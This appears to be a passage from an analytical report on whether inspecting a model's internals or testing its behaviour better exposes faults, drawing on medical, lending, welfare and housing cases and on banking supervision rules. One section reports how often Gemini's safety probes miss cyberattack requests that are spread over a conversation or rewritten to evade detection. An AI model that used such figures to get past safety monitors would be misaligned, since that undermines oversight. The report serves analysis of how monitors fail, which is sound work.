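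Reading a model does not settle what to do about it. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at the ages of 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement, and that the second may come from doctors treating very old patients differently or may be an accident of the data. They can't tell from the curve which explanations are right. They also can't tell from the model how much risk to assign to asthma, because few asthmatic patients in the records went without intensive care.

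Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An inspector would have needed to know the model's purpose to decide whether to clear it.

A model's size also limits this kind of inspection. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that used nearly 4,000 fields to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method, but it had 4,456 terms, so they illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. A validator who checked individual predictions this way could still miss a fault in a term that affected few people.

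### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Neural networks that interpret X-rays have no list of meaningful fields for an inspector to read. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one on images from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

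About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could predict pneumonia well by recognising which hospital an image came from. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Testing revealed the problem without images from a third hospital. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, both far below its score on the mixture, because recognising the hospital does not help when all the images come from the same one. A lender could run the same check by measuring accuracy separately within each branch or sales channel.

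Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied how much the pneumonia rates differed between the two training hospitals. When 5% of the training images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but a developer who looked only at results from the training hospitals would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

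Heat maps highlighted one of the cues, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. However, these maps came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to recognise the hospital, so they show that the cue was available but not that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

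In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the design of published COVID-19 detectors, whose training images with and without the disease came from different sources. The networks lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Heat maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping these markers between images changed the networks' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Testing at new hospitals had revealed the failure, the heat maps suggested a cause, and the marker swaps, another behavioural test, confirmed it.

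They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such a network, because outside testing can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that can learn to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. It might then pass tests at many hospitals but fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had the tube. This is a good reason to look at what a network relies on. A tester could also find the fault by separating the patients with tubes from those without, but would first have to think of tubes, and might get that idea from a heat map.

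These X-ray networks were research models, so nobody knows whether a hospital buying one would have noticed the problem in time.

### A sepsis alarm with a secret formula

Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. The model scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and outside researchers worried that its formula was proprietary. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

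*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

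Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and the researchers used different definitions. A hospital that wanted early warnings was relying on a model that Epic had checked against a different requirement.

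The formula would have partly revealed this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read, and that its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a hospital that saw the list of inputs would have had good reason to doubt the model's value as an early warning. Hospitals missed this warning sign because the formula was secret, not because it was too complex to read.

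But a hospital could not have learned from the formula how well the model would work on its own patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average of 0.65, with very large variation between sites. A hospital had to test the model locally to find out where in that range its own results fell.

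Epic's second version, released in 2022, adds up the results of many decision trees. It is much harder to read than the first but was more accurate at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Part of the gain may be spurious, because the new version's alerts could have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that counted towards the study's definition of sepsis. Epic had also corrected problems in its method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own records, so the improvement can't be credited to the more complex formula alone.

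Each hospital system also still needed to test the model locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set the alert threshold at a score of 37, and the University of Michigan at 14. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, even though they no longer lacked evidence about the model.

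### Robodebt and Zillow

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a rule simple enough to explain in a sentence. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated income averaging to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But the benefit each person was entitled to depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight.

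Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26}=1{,}000$$

dollars a fortnight for the whole year. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and conclude that she had claimed too much. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

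Anyone who knew the rule could have worked this out, and a comparison with a few hundred sets of payslips would have shown how often it happened. In 2023, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. Officials had the internal evidence from the start, so more transparency about the calculation would have helped only if somebody with the power to stop the scheme had acted on it.

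The American property company Zillow used price forecasts to buy homes, which it then repaired and resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

Zillow could not have predicted home prices just by understanding how its model worked. Testing the model on earlier periods of rapid change might have shown how large its errors could get, though the pandemic housing market had few precedents. Shareholders who sued the company also alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. If so, even someone who understood the model perfectly would have missed part of the cause.

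When a firm bases its offers on a model, people are also more likely to accept the offers that err in their favor, a problem that an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal. Suppose half of a home buyer's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that the model is right on average. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the homes it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by an average of 2.5%. On 10,000 homes worth $300,000 each, the overpayment would total $75 million. A lender that uses a model to set interest rates has the same problem, because borrowers are most likely to accept when the model has underestimated their risk. To detect this, a firm has to check the model's errors on the offers that people accepted.

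### A lender and an insurer

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that the models would disadvantage non-white and non-citizen customers. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the company had used the models to decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price. The settlement took the place of a court order, so no court has ruled on the regulator's allegations.

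Some of the alleged causes would have been visible to anyone who read the rules. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest's three-stage process applied "knockout rules", which reject an application outright. The first allegation listed in Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* concerns the cohort default rate, a measure of how many of a college's former students default on their loans. A model that uses this rate can penalise an applicant for where she studied. Because American colleges differ greatly in their racial mix, the rate can stand in for race, as a postcode can, and a reader who knows this would recognise the risk.

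But the list of inputs would not have shown how much harm they did. To measure that, Earnest would have had to compare its decisions across groups of applicants. The regulators said the company had not assessed its models for discriminatory effects, according to the National Law Review. They also criticised its procedures for overriding the models. An inspector who studied only the models would have missed any unfairness in the overrides.

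The case of the insurer GEICO has even less to do with how a model works. *How Policyholders Can Press For Narrower AI Exclusions* (Crawford, 2026) describes an agreement that Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in May 2026 after an investigation. GEICO had used an AI-enabled tool to select a new policyholder for further review, then cancelled the policy without adequate notice, so the customer was uninsured without knowing it. The selection itself might have been well justified. GEICO could have found the fault by following a trial case through the whole procedure, including the letter to the policyholder.

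### Internal signals as commercial filters

A few companies already use model internals in their products, mainly as cheap filters. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind them. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them cost over 10,000 times less than using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request. The paper's figures come from Google DeepMind, Gemini's developer, and concern Gemini 2.5, which newer models have replaced.

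The table compares Flash with the probe Kramár and colleagues selected and with a basic probe that averages its score over the whole request. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Selected probe | Basic averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long requests | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
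| Attacks missed when spread over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks missed when rewritten to avoid detection | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary requests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues say in places that their probes outperform the language models, but Flash has the lowest overall error in their results. The selected probe's overall error is close to Flash's, but it misses about twice as many attacks of two kinds. They found it best to use the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. This combination had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

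The basic probe's failure on long requests is an example of distribution shift, since Kramár and colleagues had trained it on short texts. Suppose an attack takes up 100 of a request's 900,000 word fragments, and the probe scores each of those 1 and every other fragment 0. The average is about 0.0001, far too low to trigger an alarm. The selected probe instead averages over ten fragments at a time and uses the highest average, which here is 1. But this also gives harmless text many chances to trigger an alarm, and one probe of this general kind flagged 82% of the long ordinary requests.

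The Japanese company Rakuten uses internals to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, built the filter with Rakuten and published the results, so these figures also come from a party with an interest in them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are really personal data (*P*) with the share of personal data that the filter finds (*R*):

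$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 51% when asked to find the data directly, while a probe on its sparse autoencoder features scored 96%. The probe cost 10 to 500 times less than larger language models that did about as well.

The jump from 51% to 96% overstates the benefit of reading the model's internals, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not. Goodfire also trained an ordinary outside filter on examples, using a considerably smaller language model. This filter found as many exact matches as the probe, and more matches when partial ones were counted. Goodfire acknowledges that such a filter is the better choice for some firms, but argues that probes are easier to extend because a company can add one for each new kind of data without retraining the rest.

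Probes that used the sparse autoencoder lost less accuracy than ordinary probes when applied to Rakuten's real messages. Goodfire had trained all the probes on invented messages to protect customers' privacy. The earlier comparison across 113 datasets, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from autoencoders. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the different result, including the larger difference between training and real data and the use of Japanese text.

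Neither filter helps a firm decide whether to rely on the answers of the model that serves its customers. Google's probes classify the user's request, and Rakuten's probe reads the activations of a separate model that has no part in writing the agent's replies. Both teams also chose their probes by testing them on labelled examples, without needing to understand how they worked. These products are good evidence that using a model's internals can reduce the computation a filter needs, but they are no evidence that understanding a model justifies relying on its decisions.

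### Comparing the failures

| Case | What went wrong | Would the internals have shown it? | Would better testing have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk model | It rated asthmatic patients as low risk | Yes, a readable model did | Yes, by changing one field at a time, but not by measuring accuracy |
| Pneumonia X-rays | The network did worse at a new hospital | Partly, as heat maps showed a possible cue | Yes, and it did |
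| COVID-19 X-rays | The networks relied on markers and positioning | Yes, heat maps pointed to the markers | Yes for the loss of accuracy, but perhaps not for shortcuts that work everywhere |
| Epic Sepsis Model | It missed 67% of sepsis cases in one study | Partly, from the use of antibiotics as an input | Yes, and it did |
| Robodebt | It calculated debts that people did not owe | Yes, but officials already knew the rule | Yes, by comparing results with payslips |
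| Zillow's home buying | The company overpaid for homes | Probably not | Partly, by testing on past price swings and accepted offers |
| Earnest's lending models | They allegedly disadvantaged some groups | Partly, from the inputs and knockout rules | Yes, by comparing outcomes between groups |
| GEICO's review tool | A customer lost cover without adequate notice | No | Yes, by testing the whole procedure |

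The right kind of test would have helped in every case. Measuring accuracy on more patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, and checking the Earnest models' predictions against repayments would not have measured their effects on different groups. In several cases, the most useful internal evidence was a list of inputs, which a vendor could disclose without sharing the weights.

The answers in the last two columns are judgments made with hindsight, when it is easy to see where to look. The developers of the 1990s pneumonia model had readable rules and were worried about hidden patterns, but they still missed some. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that their rules did not cover chest pain or heart disease, so they did not know that the neural network had probably learned misleading patterns about both. Similarly, Zech and colleagues'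 network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients with 100% accuracy, but they noticed that the emergency department's scanners stored images with the colours inverted only when they looked through the images.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often inspection works. Suppose 100 lenders each have a faulty model that has passed its tests, and all of them hire team A to inspect it. The team holds back 70, and the other 30 go into use and fail. The 70 lenders have little reason to publicise a model they never used, so someone collecting news reports would find 30 failures after inspection and no successes. Research papers have the opposite bias, because a team that spends months inspecting a model and finds nothing has little to publish.

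The number of known cases also depends on which regulators pursue them. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that two American federal agencies have stopped pursuing claims about lending practices that have unequal effects without intentional discrimination, while 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their support for such claims. Fewer cases like Earnest's may therefore become public, even if the models are no fairer.

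## What supervisors and the law require, and what banks say they do

Banks had to check their models long before they used neural networks, so they have more practice than most firms at combining evidence about a model's internal workings with testing. This work, which they call model risk management, includes validating models, monitoring them and deciding who is responsible for them. Some supervisors now accept that a bank may use a model it cannot fully explain, but the law still entitles a rejected applicant to know why.

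### The two parts of a validation

From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). As before, validation includes two kinds of check. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine how the developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and the tests they ran along the way. In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's outputs with what later happened, for example, predicted defaults with actual ones. The bank keeps monitoring the model once it is in use.

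Each part can reveal faults that the other misses. At the lender whose staff phoned self-employed borrowers every month, the model predicts that 4% of those borrowers will default, and 4% do, so outcomes analysis reveals no fault. A validator assessing conceptual soundness would ask why self-employed people should be safer than employees, and might learn about the calls from the staff. A model with sensible inputs and assumptions may still predict badly after interest rates rise, and the validator would need the outcomes to see that.

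Validators can judge much of a model's conceptual soundness from documents and interviews, without evidence from its internals. In this example, nobody could have learned about the phone calls from the model's weights.

The 2026 guidance loosens the link further. The agencies write that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. This is realistic, since no economic theory explains a neural network's weights. But benchmarking only compares outputs, and the agencies do not define "interpretability measures", which could include methods such as SHAP that also work by running the model. A bank could therefore carry out both parts of a validation without any evidence of how the model works internally.

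That may be a smaller loss than it sounds, because benchmarking can be very effective. In the town divided by a river, the income and postcode models would have given different answers for 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants who came after the factory closed. A lender that ran both models would have noticed within weeks, without knowing how either worked, whereas defaults might have taken a year to rise. But benchmarking fails when both models have the same fault. For example, any model fitted to the records of borrowers who received monthly phone calls is likely to rate the self-employed as safe.

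SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They also called its 2011 predecessor, SR 11-7, guidance. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Some banks may go on treating the new version as an obligation.

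The OCC also seems to have withdrawn its handbook on model risk, which a bulletin from the OCC (2026) lists alongside the 2011 guidance. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook required a bank to decide whether a model was explainable enough for its intended use when validators struggled to judge the model's conceptual soundness. This was one of the more direct American requirements on this subject, and SR 26-2 has no equivalent.

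The agencies' guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, would probably not count as a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers the scoring models that a bank can test against known outcomes, but not language models, for which right answers are often hard to find.

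### The OCC's framework for language models and agents

Reactions to that exclusion differed. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, according to the American Banker article. The article argues that rigid use of the 2011 rules had slowed sensible projects, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (May 2026) noted that the OCC had listed lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI, and that the agencies planned to request information on how banks manage the risks of AI models.

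On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Under a recent executive order, federal agencies use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this was the first framework specifically for AI from a federal bank regulator. State bank supervisors had published their own in September.

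The framework (OCC, 2026) groups sixteen components under six pillars. The table's last column applies them to an invented lender whose AI agent reads applicants' payslips.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The payslip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may extract salaries but not approve loans |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A misread salary could cause a wrongful refusal |
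| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Staff check any salary that differs from the application form |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of credit receives a monthly count of errors |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect failures, recover and keep operating | Staff can take over, and the lender can find the applicants affected |
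| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testers submit altered payslips and count how many staff catch |

The list resembles the Verification Coverage standard that Konrad and colleagues proposed, but the OCC does not make approval depend on the weakest component. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and banks do not have to use the framework to assess themselves.

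The OCC treats explainability as one of seven factors that help an examiner place a use of AI in one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the other six as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, and where the system came from. A model that nobody can explain may therefore face tighter controls, but the OCC does not forbid it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC also does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier.

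The standard for explainability is also fairly modest. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the explainability factor concerns whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling applicants why they were refused. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

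A lender could meet this test with a language model it does not understand, as long as the model only extracts the salary and a readable scorecard makes the decision. If a language model makes the whole decision and writes its own reasons, the lender may not know whether those reasons reflect how the model reached the decision, and an examiner would have to ask how the lender had checked.

Some commentators want supervisors to ask for this kind of tracing. An article in Open Banker argues that banks should be able to see enough to link an error to a particular component, decision or input, but don't need to understand how the model works internally. If a log shows that the payslip agent passed a monthly salary to the scorecard as an annual one, staff can fix that step without knowing anything about the model's activations. The article concedes that such logs may be incomplete and that a model's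 written reasoning can be unfaithful. Michael Hsu, who used to run the OCC, has also called for explanations of language models to focus more on decisions, according to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*.

The OCC puts more weight on repeated testing than on explanation. According to the National Law Review, the OCC recognises that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that give varying outputs, change often or depend on another company's model. The OCC suggests testing with hostile inputs and checking whether similar prompts produce different behaviour. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

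### When to accept a model that nobody fully understands

The United Arab Emirates has the strictest supervisory rule on this subject. Under standards its central bank issued in 2022, a firm must not consider a third party's model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues contrast this with the approaches in Japan and the United States. Japan's supervisor accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on benchmarking and on testing how a vendor's model responds to changed inputs.

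The Emirati rule sensibly stops a bank from relying on a vendor's assurances. But applied literally, it would exclude every leading language model, since even the developers understand only part of what their models compute. It could also allow a bad model that the bank fully understands, such as a scorecard that awards points only for postcode.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that assists supervisors, want more flexibility. They notice an irony in the existing rules. Supervisors expect banks to treat a model that is hard to explain as riskier, and to apply stricter requirements to riskier models, so the demand for explanations falls hardest on the models least able to supply them. They would first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by comparing the two on a variety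 of substantially different inputs. Then they would allow a waiver for a complex model if all of the following hold:

- its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models
- it falls only slightly short of the standard for explanations
- the bank takes account of how risky the use is
- the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent testing, human oversight and automatic cut-offs

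The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the earlier example, 5% of the people approved by the readable model would default, compared with 4.8% for the complex one. If the lender tried the models on separate groups and each approved 50,000 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.27 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2-point difference itself. The lender would do better to run both models on the same past borrowers and compare only the cases where they disagree. Suppose both models would approve the same 45,000 people, and each would approve 5,000 whom the other would refuse. If 700 of the readable model's 5,000 defaulted and only 600 of the complex model's, the difference would be about three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance.

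Some safeguards would reveal more about a faulty model than others. One tests whether outputs stay consistent under varying conditions. The postcode model is perfectly consistent, so it would pass every time if testers only repeated the same applications. A cut-off that stopped the model when its approval rate became unusual would also miss the fault, because the model approved 5,000 people both before and after the town changed. Comparing the model with a simple one on very different inputs would expose the fault at once, as long as those inputs included a northerner with a low income. If supervisors grant waivers, this comparison deserves more emphasis than consistency tests.

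Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold are a special case, because a bank profits if the model underestimates its risks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote in 2001 that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its ratings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models here only for certain kinds of risk, or with a stricter version of the existing output floor. The floor works as follows. If *S* is the bank's total of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and *M* is the total from its own models, the bank must use

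$$\max(M,\; kS).$$

Basel III, the current international standard, sets *k* at 72.5%. If *S* is £10 billion and a bank's model gives £5 billion, the bank must use £7.25 billion. A floor of 85% would raise that to £8.5 billion. The floor limits how much damage the model can do by being wrong, but it gives nobody a better reason to believe the model.

### The reasons a lender owes an applicant

A refused applicant cares less about a model's average accuracy than about why the lender refused her, whether it had its facts right, and what she could change. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that this duty applies even to lenders that use black-box models, according to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I*. In 2023 the bureau added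 that a lender breaks the law if it picks the closest reason from a sample checklist and that reason does not sufficiently reflect the real one, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023) reports. The bureau was interpreting the law in both statements, and the duty itself comes from the Act and its regulation. The OCC's framework of November 2026 refers to notices giving these reasons as a legal obligation, and the OCC adds that using AI does not change a bank's obligations.

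American law requires a faithful explanation, but does not specify which to give when there are several. The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can choose the items on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

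| | Income | Debts | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 17 | 16 | 22 | 55 |
| Average of those who just passed | 22 | 18 | 21 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 26 | 25 | 75 |

Her main shortfall is in income by the first method, where she is 5 points behind, and in debts by the second, where she is 10 points behind. Both accounts are accurate, and they differ even though the scorecard is very simple. The first is probably more useful to someone who wants to know how to pass next time.

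The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It also gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained the second right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not be, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. If the agency wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which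 would weigh the two interests.

A company that does not know how its model works internally could satisfy part of this right by running the model again with different inputs. The court asked for something an applicant can use, so a neural network's full weights would not qualify.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the developer must make a system transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 86 gives a person adversely affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. All three were due to apply from 2 August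 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it seems unclear how much it gives applicants before then.

None of these rights guarantees a good decision. If the lender in the divided town used the postcode model and told each of the 1,000 southerners with high incomes that it refused them because of where they live, it would be giving them the true reason for a bad decision. Using the income model without sending any reasons would break the law, but the lender's decisions would be much more reliable.

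Reasons can still improve reliability indirectly, because applicants know things that the lender does not. The lender would never have found those 1,000 wrongful refusals in its repayment records. If even 5% of those applicants complained about being refused for their postcode, the lender would have 50 letters about the fault. If it had instead ticked "insufficient income" on a checklist, some would have noticed the error, but others would have assumed the lender knew best. Applicants can't catch every fault, however. An applicant can spot a salary that is wrong by a factor of twelve, but she can't tell that the model has misjudged the risk of lending to people in her trade. And the 1,000 northerners who got loans they were likely to default on would receive no refusal letter and have no reason to complain.

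### What a bank can find out about a rented model

Few firms have the money or computing power to build a large language model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a firm using one may never learn how the developer trained it, or on what data. To protect trade secrets, a vendor may also refuse to let an independent validator see how its model works. For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or method, but still describes understanding the model's design and development data as sound practice. The bank therefore has to rely on its own tests and whatever the vendor chooses to disclose.

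The OCC holds the bank responsible anyway. Greenberg Traurig notes that this also applies when a software vendor has built its product on another company's model. The bank may then depend on a developer it has no contract with, and may not know which model it is using.

A bank can use its contract to obtain some of the evidence it lacks. The National Law Review's account of the framework mentions advance notice of material changes and rights to monitor, test, restrict or stop using the system. Mayer Brown advises banks to write down in testable terms what an agent may do, for example that it may answer questions about an account but may not waive a fee. These measures make behavioural evidence more useful, since a bank that gets notice of each new version knows when it has to test again. They don't give the bank any evidence of how the model works internally.

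Retesting can take underwriters less time than the 7,500 hours they spent reviewing the first 30,000 decisions. If they wrote down the right decision for each file before seeing the model's, the lender can run a new version on the same files, compare the results automatically, and have underwriters review only the disagreements. But the lender must keep the files away from the vendor, or the next version may have learned the answers in training.

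The other option is an open-weight model, which a bank can download, inspect and run on its own machines. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated from benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That lag matters little for a task such as reading payslips, but benchmark scores are averages over many tasks. Attackers also often manipulated this model in the tests that Fakti.bg reported, which matters more than the lag to a lender whose applicants supply the documents.

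Having access to a model's weights also does not mean understanding the model. In the experiments on planted faults, investigators with full access often learned more by talking to the model in the right way than by studying its activations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when the weights are published, it is still hard to predict a model's behaviour or establish its limits, and the developer may still keep the training data secret.

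The surest benefit of an open-weight model is that it stays the same until the bank changes it, so the bank's tests remain valid for longer. The bank can also train a probe on the model's activations to flag likely errors, which it can't do with a model that it only queries. If a better inspection method appears later, the bank can apply it to the model already in use. But the bank must pay for the hardware and for people who can run the model safely.

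### What banks say they do

FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times group, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries for a 2026 report sponsored by the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Of these executives, 63% said they would consider accepting less transparency in return for better performance, and only 18% said they had fully embedded AI governance.

If both figures refer to the same 300 people, some of the executives open to less transparency must lack fully embedded governance. Even if everyone in the 18% were among the 63%, that would leave

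$$63\%-18\%=45\%,$$

or 135 executives, who would consider a less transparent model without having the full set of procedures in place. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow less explainable models only with extra safeguards, so this is the group that should worry a supervisor.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Executives who agree to answer a survey about AI are unlikely to be typical, so the results are less certain than those of a random sample of 300, which would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. An average of ten respondents per country is too few to show much about any one country. The sponsors sell AI software to banks, so they may gain from a finding that banks want better performance and have not yet finished setting up their governance.

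The questions are also vague. An executive who "would consider" a trade-off might still reject it. "Transparency" could mean a readable scorecard, a SHAP report, a reasoning trace or access to the weights. An executive willing to give up the SHAP report but not the scorecard would give the same answer as one willing to give up both.

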